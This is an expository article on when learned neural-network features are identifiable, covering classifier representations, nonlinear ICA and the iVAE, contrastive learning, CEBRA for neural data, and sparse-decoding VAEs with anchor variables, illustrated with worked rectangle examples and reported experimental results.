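For example, a classifier could label rectangles "wide", "tall" or "small" using their width w and height h as features, with scores of w, h and 0. For a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, the log-odds against "small" are 3 for "wide" and 4 for "tall", which gives probabilities of about 27, 72 and 1 per cent. A second network could use the features p = 0.6w + 0.8h and q = 0.8w − 0.6h, and compute the same scores as 0.6p + 0.8q, 0.8p − 0.6q and 0. For this rectangle p is 5 and q is 0, which again gives log-odds of 3 and 4. The features can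 therefore be rotated without changing the scores, but they cannot be distorted by, for example, replacing h with h³, because no weighted sum of w and h³ equals h for every rectangle.

Without the label "tall", the only remaining log-odds are those of "wide" against "small", which equal w. The other feature could then be h, h³ or anything else. Roeder and colleagues exclude such cases with a diversity condition, which requires that there be a choice of labels for which L and L′ are invertible. This requires at least M + 1 labels, whose M difference vectors must be linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. A classifier with ten classes can satisfy the condition only if its last layer has at most nine features. The smallest GPT-2 model has more than enough labels, with about 50,000 tokens for 768 features.

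Roeder and colleagues consider linear independence a mild assumption because randomly initialised vectors are practically never exactly dependent. But if the difference vectors are close to dependent, a tiny change in the log-odds may correspond to a large change in the features.

The theorem compares trained networks only with one another, so it establishes statistical, not structural, identifiability. It also assumes that the networks assign exactly equal probabilities. Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis to test how well the conclusion holds in real training runs. This method finds weighted sums of one network's features that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. An average correlation of 1 means that a linear map connects the representations. In a simulation with 18 classes and two features, the features of two networks with different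 starting weights became almost linearly related after about 4,000 training steps. In networks trained to match patches of small photographs, the similarity rose with the amount of data and the size of the network.

The same paper also compares four published GPT-2 models of different sizes on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were more strongly correlated across models than the three earlier layers examined, which fits a theorem that applies only to the last layer. This isn't a strict test, because the theorem assumes that the models give the same probabilities and have the same number of features, and these four differ in both.

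### Features that do not reach the output

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both the requirement that the models have equal numbers of features and the diversity condition. Part of a representation may never affect the output. If a component of f(x) is perpendicular to every difference vector g(y) − g(y₀), it adds nothing to the log-odds. Likewise, a component of a difference vector has no effect if it is perpendicular to every f(x). The paper therefore projects both sets of vectors onto the subspaces that do affect the dot product. It proves that two next-token predictors give the same probabilities if and only if their projections are related by invertible linear maps that together preserve the dot products.

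The relevant subspace therefore has the same number of dimensions in all models that give the same probabilities, even if one model has 768 features and another has 1,600. Outside that subspace, the features can differ in any way. If the rectangle classifier had a third feature, the grey level, with zero weight in all three scores, replacing that feature with its cube, or with the product of width and height, would not change any prediction.

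The title refers to the simple linear patterns that researchers often find in language models. For example, the difference between the weight vectors of "easy" and "easiest" tends to be parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that the two differences are parallel within the relevant subspace exactly when some non-zero constant β satisfies

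ln [p(easy | s) / p(easiest | s)] = β · ln [p(lucky | s) / p(luckiest | s)]

for every preceding text s. This equation contains only probabilities. If one model has the pattern, every model with the same probabilities has it too, and if one lacks it, all of them do.

They prove a similar result for linear probes, which are weighted sums of a model's features used to detect a property of the input. Suppose someone appends the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text, and the model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no". In some models, a weighted sum of the features computed from the text alone, plus a constant, equals the log-odds of "yes" against "no". If one model has such a probe and the directions involved lie in the relevant subspaces, every equivalent model has one too.

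The result explains why a pattern would be shared, but not why it arises or whether it means anything. Marconato and colleagues note that the differences between meaningless strings such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could also be parallel. The theory also doesn't fully explain published plots, which show parallel differences in the whole representation, while the theorem guarantees them only within the relevant subspace. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the chosen number of features, the architecture or the training algorithm restricts the models more than the theorem's assumptions do.

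### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that networks with nearly equal predictions need not have nearly equivalent features. They measured the difference between predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of one model. It is zero only if the predictions are identical.

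The difficulty arises because the features in the derivation above depend on log-odds, and very small probabilities can have very different logarithms. Suppose there are two labels, and one network gives the wrong one a probability of 1 in 100,000 while another gives it 1 in a billion. The KL divergence between their output distributions is less than 0.0001, but the log-odds are about −11.5 and −20.7, so the features or the weight vectors have to differ considerably.

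Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction. They place the labels' weight vectors around a circle, all with the same length ρ, and let the features of each input point roughly towards the vector of its correct label. For a second model, they shuffle the labels around the circle and move each cluster of inputs along with its label. The clusters now have different neighbours, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map connects the two sets of features. As ρ grows, both models assign almost all probability to the correct label, so their predictions converge while the features stay where they were. In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18, but the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

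Two models can therefore both have losses arbitrarily close to the minimum and still have unrelated features. In the previous section's terms, the features are identifiable but lack inverse stability, much like the mean of the simulated coin.

It is less clear how often ordinary training produces pairs of networks with nearly identical predictions but different features. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers with only two features on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their features had an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. This shows that clusters can change places between runs and that equal performance doesn't imply similar features. However, the KL divergence between the networks was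 about 1.1, so their predictions were too different for them to be an example of such a pair. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar predictions and more similar features, which suggests that large networks may avoid the worst cases.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between predictions that does limit how much the features can differ. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, rescales them by how much each model's log-odds vary, and takes the largest remaining discrepancy over a set of labels and inputs. If this distance is at most ε and each model has M features, the dissimilarity of the features after suitable linear maps is at most 2Mε. A dissimilarity of 0 is a perfect match and values near 1 mean almost no relation, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is about 0.00065 for 768 features.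 For the two CIFAR-10 networks, which have two features each, it is 0.25, but the measured distance was about 1.55.

### From agreement to the latent variables

The classifier results above concern agreement between networks. In 2024, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* that, under added assumptions about how the data arise, a classifier can recover the latent variables themselves up to a linear map. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the average of −ln p(y | x) over examples, where y is the correct label.

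In the model, the latent variables of an example form a vector z of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its examples scatter around that centre with a density proportional to exp(α v_c·z). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a round Gaussian cloud on the surface of the sphere. α sets how tightly the examples cluster and is the same for all classes. The theorem also assumes that the centres are numerous and spread out, that different latent vectors produce different inputs, and that training reaches the global minimum of the loss.

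These assumptions have a convenient consequence. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the true probability of a class as

p(c | x) = exp(α v_c·z) / Σ exp(α v_c′·z).

This is the softmax formula again, with z in place of the features and αv_c in place of the weight vectors. A network that minimises the cross-entropy has to match these probabilities. The earlier derivation therefore applies with the data-generating process in place of the other network, and the learned features must be a linear map of z. This structural guarantee holds only if the process has this form.

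Reizinger and colleagues ran simulations with a closely related task, in which every training example has its own label and the network learns to recognise varied copies of that example. They measured how well a linear map from the features predicted the latent variables on new data. The baseline had five latent variables, 100 classes, 1,000 training examples and a clustering strength of 10. The table gives the R² of these predictions when the weight vectors could have any length.

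| Change from the baseline | R² |
|---|---|
| none | 99.0% |
| 10 latent variables | 93.0% |
| 20 latent variables | 81.9% |
| 10 classes | 90.0% |
| 1,000 classes | 99.2% |
| clustering strength 50 | 72.5% |
| Gaussian scatter (violates the assumptions) | 98.6% |
| Laplace scatter (violates the assumptions) | 85.4% |

Recovery was worst with very tight clusters, even though these satisfy the assumptions. A likely reason, which also underlies the theorem by Nielsen and colleagues, is that when classes barely overlap, the correct label is almost certain for every example, so the loss hardly depends on where an example lies within its cluster. Gaussian scatter violates the assumptions but did almost no harm. Meeting the assumptions is therefore not enough for good recovery from finite data, and it is not always necessary.

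Reizinger and colleagues also report that networks trained on simple classification tasks recovered the known factors of a standard disentanglement benchmark up to a linear map. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, linear maps could predict stand-ins for factors of variation from the networks' representations. The ImageNet result is weaker evidence for the theorem, because nobody knows the true latent variables of photographs or whether they cluster as the theorem assumes.

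Their broad conclusion is that almost any classification task is enough to recover the latent variables up to a linear map. The "almost" is needed because the derivation assumes that the class centres are spread out. If the class centres of the rectangles differed only in width, the labels would contain no information about height, and the derivation would not determine it.

### Which directions are features

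Identifying a representation up to a linear transformation doesn't determine which of its directions are features. One network may represent a rectangle's width with a single feature, while an equivalent network spreads it across all its features.

The labels give some directions a definite meaning, but they don't single out a set of features. In the rectangle classifier, the difference between the weight vectors of "wide" and "small" gives the log-odds of these two labels, and every equivalent network has a corresponding direction. The log-odds of "wide" and "tall" relative to "small" are w and h, while those of "small" and "tall" relative to "wide" are −w and h − w. Both pairs contain the same information and are easy to read, and the choice of reference label is arbitrary. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than a billion pairs of labels, each with its own log-odds, for a representation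 of perhaps 768 dimensions. These directions also describe the outputs, and the input properties that the network uses to compute them may lie along other directions.

The assumptions of Reizinger and colleagues leave the same freedom. If the sphere of latent variables and all the class centres rotate together, every dot product v_c·z stays the same. The rotated variables fit the assumptions as well as the original ones, so even someone who knew all the class probabilities exactly could not tell which axes were the real ones.

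Choosing among the directions requires a constraint that most linear maps would break. After the network is trained, a sparse autoencoder imposes one by reconstructing each representation from only a few directions. However, separate runs of the autoencoder often find different directions.

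## Recovering features from independence and side information

Independence can single out directions if the latent variables are not Gaussian and the decoder only forms weighted sums. With a flexible decoder, independence is not enough by itself, but it can be if researchers also observe something that changes the distribution of the latent variables, such as the time of a recording.

### Linear mixtures

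Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are x = As, where s is a vector of independent latent variables, called sources, and A is an unknown invertible matrix. If at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine both A and s up to the order, scale and sign of the sources, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) explain in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning*. Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved the underlying result in the 1950s.

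Suppose the width w and height h of the rectangles are independent and uniform. Each is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it lies between −1.73 and 1.73. We observe two weighted sums of w and h, but not the weights. Simple algebra turns these sums into two uncorrelated features with standard deviation 1, which must be w and h up to a rotation or reflection. These features could be mixtures such as p = 0.6w + 0.8h and q = 0.8w − 0.6h, which are also uncorrelated.

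But p and q are not independent. The largest possible p is 2.42, which requires both w and h to be at their maximum, and then q can only be 0.35. The dependence also shows in the average of p²q², which is 0.45 here but would be 1 for independent features with unit variance. ICA can therefore rotate the features until the dependence disappears, which happens only when they are w and h again, possibly swapped or with reversed signs. For Gaussian sources the average is 1 at every angle, so it can't be used to find the rotation.

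### How a changing distribution helps

Hyvärinen and colleagues give an intuitive reason why time can help recover the features when the decoder is flexible. If the distribution of the sources changes during a recording, the features have to be independent in every segment, and a wrong solution that gives independent features in one segment may not do so in another.

Let w and h be independent Gaussians with variance 1 in segment A. Then p and q are independent too. In segment B, the variance of w rises to 4 while that of h stays at 1. The covariance of p and q becomes 0.48 × 4 − 0.48 × 1 = 1.44, so they are no longer independent and cannot be the sources. Changes in variance can therefore identify even Gaussian sources, which linear ICA cannot separate.

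The segment number is an example of side information, an observed variable u that changes the distribution of the latent variables. A class label or the soundtrack of a video can also serve as side information. The latent variables only need to be independent for each value of u. If some segments contain mostly large rectangles, width and height are correlated over the whole recording, but they may be independent within each segment.

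### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a general theorem and a network, the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE). Their model first draws the latent vector z from a distribution that depends on u, and then produces the data from z:

p(x, z | u) = p(x | z) p(z | u), with x = D(z) + ε.

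D is the decoder and ε is independent noise. The distribution of z, called the conditional prior, is a product with one factor for each of the n latent variables:

p(z | u) = Πᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] · exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

The k functions Tᵢⱼ are the statistics of latent variable i. They determine which aspects of its distribution can change with u, and the coefficients λᵢⱼ(u) determine how much each statistic contributes at a given u. The factor Qᵢ does not depend on u, and Zᵢ(u) makes the density integrate to 1. A Gaussian whose mean μ and variance σ² both depend on u has k = 2 statistics, z and z², with coefficients μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

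The theorem's main condition is that u takes at least nk + 1 values with sufficiently different effects. Specifically, the matrix L with columns λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀) must be invertible, where λ(u) is the list of all nk numbers λᵢⱼ(u). Two latent variables with two statistics each therefore require at least five values of u. The decoder must also be injective, meaning it never maps two different latent vectors to the same output. Finally, no statistic may be redundant.

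The proof compares two models that give the same distribution of x for every u:

1. **Remove the noise.** If two distributions become equal when the same independent noise is added to each, they were equal before. This holds for Gaussian noise and most other common kinds.
2. **Subtract a reference.** The logarithm of the noise-free density contains the sum of the terms Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ)λᵢⱼ(u), a term that depends only on u, and terms for the fixed part of the prior and for how the decoder stretches space. The last two are the same for every u, so subtracting the equation for u₀ cancels them, however complicated the decoder is.
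3. **Solve for the statistics.** The nk remaining equations are LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(z̃) + b, where the tilde marks the second model and b is a constant vector. Since L is invertible, T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c for a fixed matrix A and vector c. Khemakhem and colleagues then show that A is invertible.

The subtraction is the one that determined a classifier's features up to a linear map, with u in place of the label.

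Three segments are enough for two zero-mean Gaussians if only their variances change, because then k = 1. Let the variances of w and h be 1 and 1 in segment A, 4 and 1 in segment B, and 1 and 4 in segment C. For any picture, the log-density in B minus the log-density in A is

(3/8)w² − ln 2.

The same subtraction for C and A gives (3/8)h² − ln 2. Both differences depend only on the distribution of the pictures, so every model that fits the data must reproduce them.

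The remaining linear map usually reduces to a reordering. Suppose a rival model has features r and s, and w² = ar² + bs² + c. The slope of w² is zero along the line w = 0. If a and b are both non-zero, the slope of the right-hand side is zero only at the point r = s = 0. A smooth invertible relation between the two sets of features can't turn a line into a point, so a or b must be zero, and w depends on only one of the rival features.

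Khemakhem and colleagues prove this reduction for k = 1 if the statistics both rise and fall, as z² does, and for k ≥ 2 if the statistics and decoder are smooth enough. Each learned feature is then an invertible function of one latent variable. The exception is a Gaussian whose mean changes while its variance stays fixed. If w and h always have equal variance, p and q are independent in every segment and only their means change between segments, so the model can fit the data equally well with p and q as its features. A class label that only shifts the means is therefore not enough to identify individual Gaussian features.

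### From the assumptions to a network

Most of the assumptions correspond to a part of the iVAE or of its loss:

| Assumption | How the iVAE implements it |
|---|---|
| u changes the distribution of the latent variables | A small network computes the prior's means and variances from u |
| The latent variables are independent given u | The prior has a separate mean and variance for each feature and no correlations |
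| The data are the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise | The loss contains the squared reconstruction error |
| Different latent vectors give different data | An invertible decoder guarantees this, but an ordinary one does not |
| u has at least nk + 1 sufficiently different values | Only the data can satisfy this |

Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x, u) ‖ p(z | u)),

where q(z | x, u) is the encoder's distribution over feature values and E averages over it. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the penalty of an ordinary variational autoencoder, except that the encoder's distribution has to stay close to a different prior for each u. The encoder also takes u as an input, so computing features for new data in this way requires knowing u.

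Khemakhem and colleagues prove that this training finds the right parameters, up to the permitted changes, if the data are infinite, the optimisation succeeds and the encoder can represent the exact distribution of z given x and u. In their experiments, the encoder produces only Gaussians with independent components, which generally cannot match that distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues think such approximations are unlikely to converge exactly to the right solution, though the bias may be negligible.

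On artificial data with five latent variables, 40 segments and 1,000 points per segment, the iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the latent variables. Plots from a smaller demonstration, with two latent variables and five segments (the minimum for k = 2), show that the iVAE separated the variables and the ordinary autoencoder didn't. The published paper also claimed a guarantee for discrete data, but Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof. The theorem therefore doesn't cover discrete data such as words, though their experiments suggest that recovery is possible with discrete data too.

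### Telling time segments apart

Time-contrastive learning achieves a similar result without a decoder. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) cut a recording into segments and trained a network to predict which segment each data point came from. An optimal classifier has to compute the point's log-density in each segment relative to the first. Its last hidden layer therefore equals statistics of the sources, such as their squares or absolute values, up to a linear map. This requires the sources to change across segments sufficiently independently of one another.

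Linear ICA then removes the linear map. Hyvärinen and colleagues note in their 2023 review that this step requires the number of segments to grow to infinity and the distributions to vary randomly between them. With few segments, the variances of two sources may happen to rise and fall together, so their squares are correlated over the whole recording, which violates linear ICA's assumption of independence. In simulations with 20 sources, recovery improved with more segments and worsened as the mixing became more nonlinear.

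The classifier in time-contrastive learning can also label segments accurately without recovering the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues showed this on data they generated, in which one observed quantity was enough to identify the segment. The iVAE, which has to model all of the data, did not fail in this way.

Other methods use the order of observations instead of changes in their distribution. In permutation-contrastive learning, a network learns to distinguish real pairs of consecutive observations from pairs with shuffled times. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of sources that follow

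sᵢ(t) = rᵢ(sᵢ(t − 1)) + nᵢ(t),

where nᵢ is random. This model is identifiable if rᵢ is nonlinear or nᵢ is non-Gaussian. Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA*, extended such guarantees to spatial data and to noise of unknown distribution, whereas the iVAE theorem assumes that the noise distribution is known. Their framework requires no separately observed side variable, but the sources still need sufficiently strong and non-Gaussian dependence over time or space.

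### Learning from pairs of similar examples

Many image networks learn by contrastive training. The network receives pairs of related pictures, such as two crops of one photograph, and learns to give related pictures similar features and unrelated pictures different ones. The side information is which pictures are related. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* that this training can recover latent variables without labels.

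Their loss for a pair x and x̃ with M unrelated examples x₁, …, x_M is

−log [ e^(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / (e^(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σ e^(f(x)·f(xᵢ)/τ)) ],

where f is the encoder and τ is a fixed constant. The theorem assumes that latent vectors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the partners of z scatter around it in the same way as the examples of a class in the previous section, with a density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). As M grows, minimising the loss amounts to matching this density. The encoder must then preserve the dot product between every two latent vectors, apart from a constant factor. Only rotations and reflections do that, so the features are unique up to these and an overall scale.

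A different measure of similarity can also rule out the rotations. Suppose the latent variables are spread evenly over a box, and the density of a partner falls as the sum of the absolute changes, |Δw| + |Δh|, grows. A change of 1 in width alone has size 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees turns it into changes of 0.71 in both features, for a total size of 1.41, so the rotated features no longer fit the assumed distribution. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that minimizing a loss based on this distance recovers the latent variables up to order, sign and scale.

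They tested both guarantees with ten latent variables. Linear R² was 99.4 per cent when the assumptions held and at least 98 per cent in all eleven tests that violated them. Recovery of individual variables was less robust. The MCC was 0.99 for a box-shaped feature space with the matching distance, but fell to between 0.44 and 0.60 when the space was unbounded and the true or assumed distribution of changes was Gaussian.

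The team also built a data set of 250,000 rendered images, with ten latent variables for the position, rotation, colour and lighting of an object. The latent variables fill a box. These are the results on new images:

| How the pairs arise | Feature space | Linear R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Gaussian changes | Box | 96.7% | 0.98 |
| Small Gaussian changes | Unbounded | 96.4% | 0.55 |
| Small Gaussian changes | Sphere | 65.7% | 0.42 |
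| Standard image augmentations | Sphere | 45.5% | 0.46 |

In the box, training recovers individual variables even with Gaussian changes, probably because the box's sides fix the axes, as the square's sides did in the section on identifiability. The last row is closest to common practice, where the two pictures in a pair are randomly altered copies of one image. Linear recovery is also worst in that row, so the paper's title fits an ideal case better than it fits typical contrastive training.

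### Brain recordings and molecular images

Neuroscience is a natural application because recordings come with times and often with measurements of behaviour. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2022) introduced CEBRA, a contrastive method that pairs moments of neural activity by behaviour, time or both. For recordings from the hippocampus of rats on a 1.6-metre track, the team chose pairs using position and running direction. A nearest-neighbour model then predicted a rat's position from the features with a median error of 5.8 centimetres. With shuffled training labels, the error was 44.7 centimetres.

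CEBRA's features also agreed more closely across animals than those of the methods it was compared with. Some of this agreement may come from the labels, because position shapes every rat's features. The version that used only time is better evidence of structure in the neural activity itself. It also arranged the activity in a ring, as expected when a rat runs up and down a track and its neurons distinguish the two directions. However, the comparison between animals allowed any linear map, so it doesn't show that individual features have a meaning.

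*BRAID* (2025) presents a dynamical model of brain activity and behaviour, uses CEBRA as a baseline, and notes two of CEBRA's limitations. CEBRA uses only a short window of activity at a time and does not learn explicit rules for how the features evolve. It also has no model for turning features back into behaviour or neural activity, so the comparison required separate nearest-neighbour models.

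Tests of the other methods on brain data are also indirect, because the true sources are unknown and the results show only that the features are useful or plausible. Hyvärinen and Morioka trained time-contrastive learning on magnetic recordings from nine resting volunteers. They then used the learned features in a simple classifier to tell whether the volunteers were receiving sounds, images, touch or no stimulus. The classifier was consistently more accurate with these features than with those from the baseline methods. Khemakhem and colleagues used the iVAE to infer causal links between regions around the hippocampus. Two of the links were anatomically impossible as direct connections, but both could be indirect effects. In 2023 Hyvärinen and colleagues still described the value of nonlinear ICA for real data as largely unexplored.

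Cryogenic electron microscopy produces large sets of images of individual frozen molecules, and networks can arrange the molecules by shape. In *Towards interpretable Cryo-EM*, Klindt, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2024) argue that the individual dimensions of these arrangements are often arbitrary and that identifiable models could separate the different ways a molecule moves. They suggest that future time-resolved imaging could supply the side information that nonlinear ICA requires.

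### When the conditions fail

The number of values of u limits how many latent variables the iVAE theorem can cover. With a ten-class label, nk can be at most 9, so the theorem can cover up to four latent variables whose means and variances both change. With a yes-or-no label, it can cover only one latent variable with one statistic.

More values of the side information don't help if they all change the latent variables in the same way. Suppose w and h are zero-mean Gaussians that both have variance 1 in the first segment, 4 in the second and 9 in the third. The mixed features p and q are independent in all three segments, and would be in any further segment where w and h have equal variances. One segment where the variances differ would rule out p and q.

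Side information may also leave some factors unchanged. Suppose that only the width changes between segments, while the height h and grey level g are always independent standard Gaussians. The features

h cos w + g sin w and g cos w − h sin w

rotate height and grey level by an angle that depends on the width. For every width they are again independent standard Gaussians, so no segment can distinguish them from h and g, although each depends on all three latent variables. If the height were the only unchanged factor, it would still be recoverable, because for a given width any smooth change other than rescaling or reversing it would make its distribution non-Gaussian. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. Time-contrastive learning can also discard unchanging sources as noise if the network has fewer features than there are sources, which is a problem if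 one of those sources matters to the reader.

Dependence between the latent variables is harder to detect. The iVAE's prior cannot represent dependence within a segment, a restriction that *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* criticises. Suppose width w and height h are zero-mean Gaussians with variance 1 in three segments, with correlations of 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The features w + h and w − h are then independent in every segment. Their variances are 3 and 1 in the first segment, 1 and 3 in the second, and 2 and 2 in the third, which is enough variation for the theorem to apply. With enough data and successful training, the iVAE would therefore fit the data perfectly and return the sum and difference of width and height in every run. Some models allow dependent latent variables, but a user has to suspect the dependence before choosing one.

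## Recovering features by limiting which outputs each one affects

Most of the guarantees in the previous section require latent variables that are independent, at least once the side information is known. Other guarantees allow correlated latent variables but require that each one influence only some of the observed variables. In a mathematics test, for example, skill in geometry affects the answers to the geometry questions but not to the algebra questions. The table of which latent variable affects which observed variable can then be enough to determine the features.

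### Why a rotation breaks the pattern

Suppose the data are five slightly noisy measurements of each rectangle instead of pictures. The second column of the table gives these measurements in terms of width w and height h, and the third in terms of the mixed features p = 0.6w + 0.8h and q = 0.8w − 0.6h.

| Measurement | With w and h | With p and q |
|---|---|---|
| Top edge | w | 0.6p + 0.8q |
| Bottom edge | w | 0.6p + 0.8q |
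| Left edge | h | 0.8p − 0.6q |
| Right edge | h | 0.8p − 0.6q |
| Average side | 0.5w + 0.5h | 0.7p + 0.1q |

The features w and h need six connections to the measurements, while p and q need all ten. The sum and difference of w and h need nine, because the average side depends only on the sum but every edge depends on both. The only rotations that keep the number of connections at six are quarter turns, which just swap the features or reverse their signs. The argument doesn't depend on how w and h are distributed, so it also works if wide rectangles tend to be tall.

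However, the features that sparsity favours depend on what was measured. If the data contained two measurements of w + h, two of w − h and one of w, the sum and difference would need six connections, while w and h would need nine, so sparsity would favour the sum and difference.

Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, trace the idea to linear factor analysis, where the data are x = Bz + ε for a matrix B, latent variables z and noise ε. Here too, the data cannot rule out rotations if z is Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. A remedy from 1956 forces B to be triangular, so that the first observed variable depends only on the first latent variable, the second on the first two, and so on. No rotation preserves this pattern, but the features now depend on the order of the data set's columns. A newer remedy requires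 only that each latent variable have at least two observed variables, in any columns, that depend on no other latent variable. The four edges of the rectangle meet this requirement.

### Sparse decoding

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, extended this result to neural networks. In their model, observed variable j is

xⱼ = fⱼ(mⱼ ⊙ z) + εⱼ,

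where z is a vector of Gaussian latent variables that may be correlated, f is a neural network and fⱼ is its output j. The vector mⱼ has one selection weight for each latent variable, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors component by component. If a selection weight is zero, that latent variable can't affect output j. For the top edge, mⱼ could be (1, 0), so the network would receive the width and a zero. The selection weights are the same for every example. This differs from sparsity of activity, where each example uses only a few features but different examples may use different ones.

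Moran and colleagues call an observed variable an anchor if it depends on only one latent variable. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- Every latent variable has at least two anchors, which depend on it through the same function.
- Two anchors of the same latent variable covary more strongly with each other than with any other observed variable.
- The variance of each latent variable exceeds its covariance with any other.

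The covariances show which observed variables are the anchors, so nobody has to know this in advance. Let w and h have variance 1 and covariance 0.6. The top edge then has a covariance of 1 with the bottom edge, 0.8 with the average side and 0.6 with the left edge, and the highest value identifies the top and bottom edges as a pair of anchors. If w and h were perfectly correlated, all three values would be 1 and would not identify the pair. Moran and colleagues give the example of news articles in which every article about sports also discusses politics and vice versa, so no pattern in the words can separate the two topics.

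Once the anchors are known, the rest of the proof is short. Two models that fit the data equally well must predict the same average for each anchor. If z₁ and z̃₁ are their versions of the first latent variable, and f and f̃ their functions for its anchors, then

f̃(z̃₁) = f(z₁), and so z̃₁ = f̃⁻¹(f(z₁)).

The right-hand side contains no other latent variable, so each feature is unique up to an invertible function of that feature alone. The order of the features is not determined.

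The proof only approximates the covariances, by treating the decoder as linear near the average input. The comparison of covariances also depends on units. If the data contained the perimeter instead of the average side, its covariance with the top edge would be 3.2, and the bottom edge would no longer stand out. The second condition excludes such cases, but Moran and colleagues verify it only for wide networks with random weights. Their claim that the result also holds for anchor functions with no inverse is doubtful. Suppose that z₁ and z₂ are independent and both anchors of z₁ depend only on its square. Another model could then reverse the sign of z₁ whenever z₂ is negative, without changing the anchors or the distribution of the latent variables.

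*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (2026) strengthens the theorem. It requires anchor functions that always rise or always fall, which rules out the square, but the two functions need to match only up to a constant factor. Anchors of the same latent variable then have proportional correlations with the other measurements, so the correlation matrix identifies them whatever the units are and also determines the number of latent variables.

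### How well sparse decoding works

Moran and colleagues fit their model as a variational autoencoder, the sparse VAE, with a spike-and-slab prior on the selection weights. Each weight comes from either a narrow distribution around zero (the spike) or a wide one (the slab). Both have the density (λ/2) exp(−λ|m|). The simulations use λ = 10 for the spike and λ = 1 for the slab, so a typical weight is about 0.1 in the spike and 1 in the slab. Training alternates between estimating the probability that each weight came from the slab and updating the networks and weights, with a stronger penalty on weights that probably came from the spike. The prior can also disconnect a latent variable from all outputs if the data don't require that variable.

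The sparse VAE relies on its prior to favour solutions that have anchors, but nothing guarantees that training will find the right solution. It doesn't search the covariances for anchors, because that would require choosing a threshold for when two covariances count as equal. It also takes more compute than an ordinary autoencoder, since the decoder has to run once for every output.

In one simulation, the outputs were noisy versions of

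z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin z₂ and 7z₁z₂,

and the correlation between z₁ and z₂ was 0.6. The network started with five latent variables, disconnected three of them and recovered the other two from 1,000 examples. An ordinary variational autoencoder recovered only z₂ fairly well. When the team varied the correlation from 0 to 0.8, the sparse VAE always separated the variables better, but its scores fell once the correlation exceeded 0.4. The functions z₁ and 2z₁ differ by a factor of two, so this example breaks the original theorem's first condition, although it is the kind of difference that the 2026 version permits.

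The true latent variables are unknown for real data, so the team measured predictive performance instead. The first three rows of the table show the negative log-likelihood of held-out data, where lower is better.

| Test | Sparse VAE | Ordinary VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 300 films by 100,000 users | 170.9 | 175.9 |
| Simulated abstracts, topic correlations close to those in training | 48.6 | 50.8 |
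| Simulated abstracts, topic correlations far from those in training | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| Accuracy in predicting the type of mouse brain cells from 558 genes | 95% | 94% |

Moran and colleagues expected the sparse VAE to perform better when the correlations between topics change after training. It did predict better, but by the same margin, 2.2, whether the change was small or large. The difference in the last row is within the variation they report for the ordinary autoencoder.

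The film results are easy to interpret. One latent variable has its largest selection weights on *Alien*, *Aliens*, *Gattaca* and *The Fifth Element*, and another on animated children's films. Non-negative matrix factorisation, a much simpler linear method, found similar groups but made worse predictions, with a score of 198.6. The main benefit of the neural network was therefore accuracy rather than interpretability.

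### Where anchors are plausible

The model assumes that an observed variable has the same meaning in every example. Column 12 of a genetic data set always refers to the same gene, and biologists expect a gene to take part in only a few processes. A variable can also refer to the same word in every document or the same question in every copy of a test. Moran and colleagues exclude images because a given pixel may show part of a face in one photograph and sky in the next.

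The pictures of centred rectangles are an exception. Every rectangle covers the centre, so the colour of a pixel in the middle row depends only on the width, and its mirror image responds identically. If the rectangles could appear anywhere, each pixel would depend on position as well as size, and width would have no anchors.

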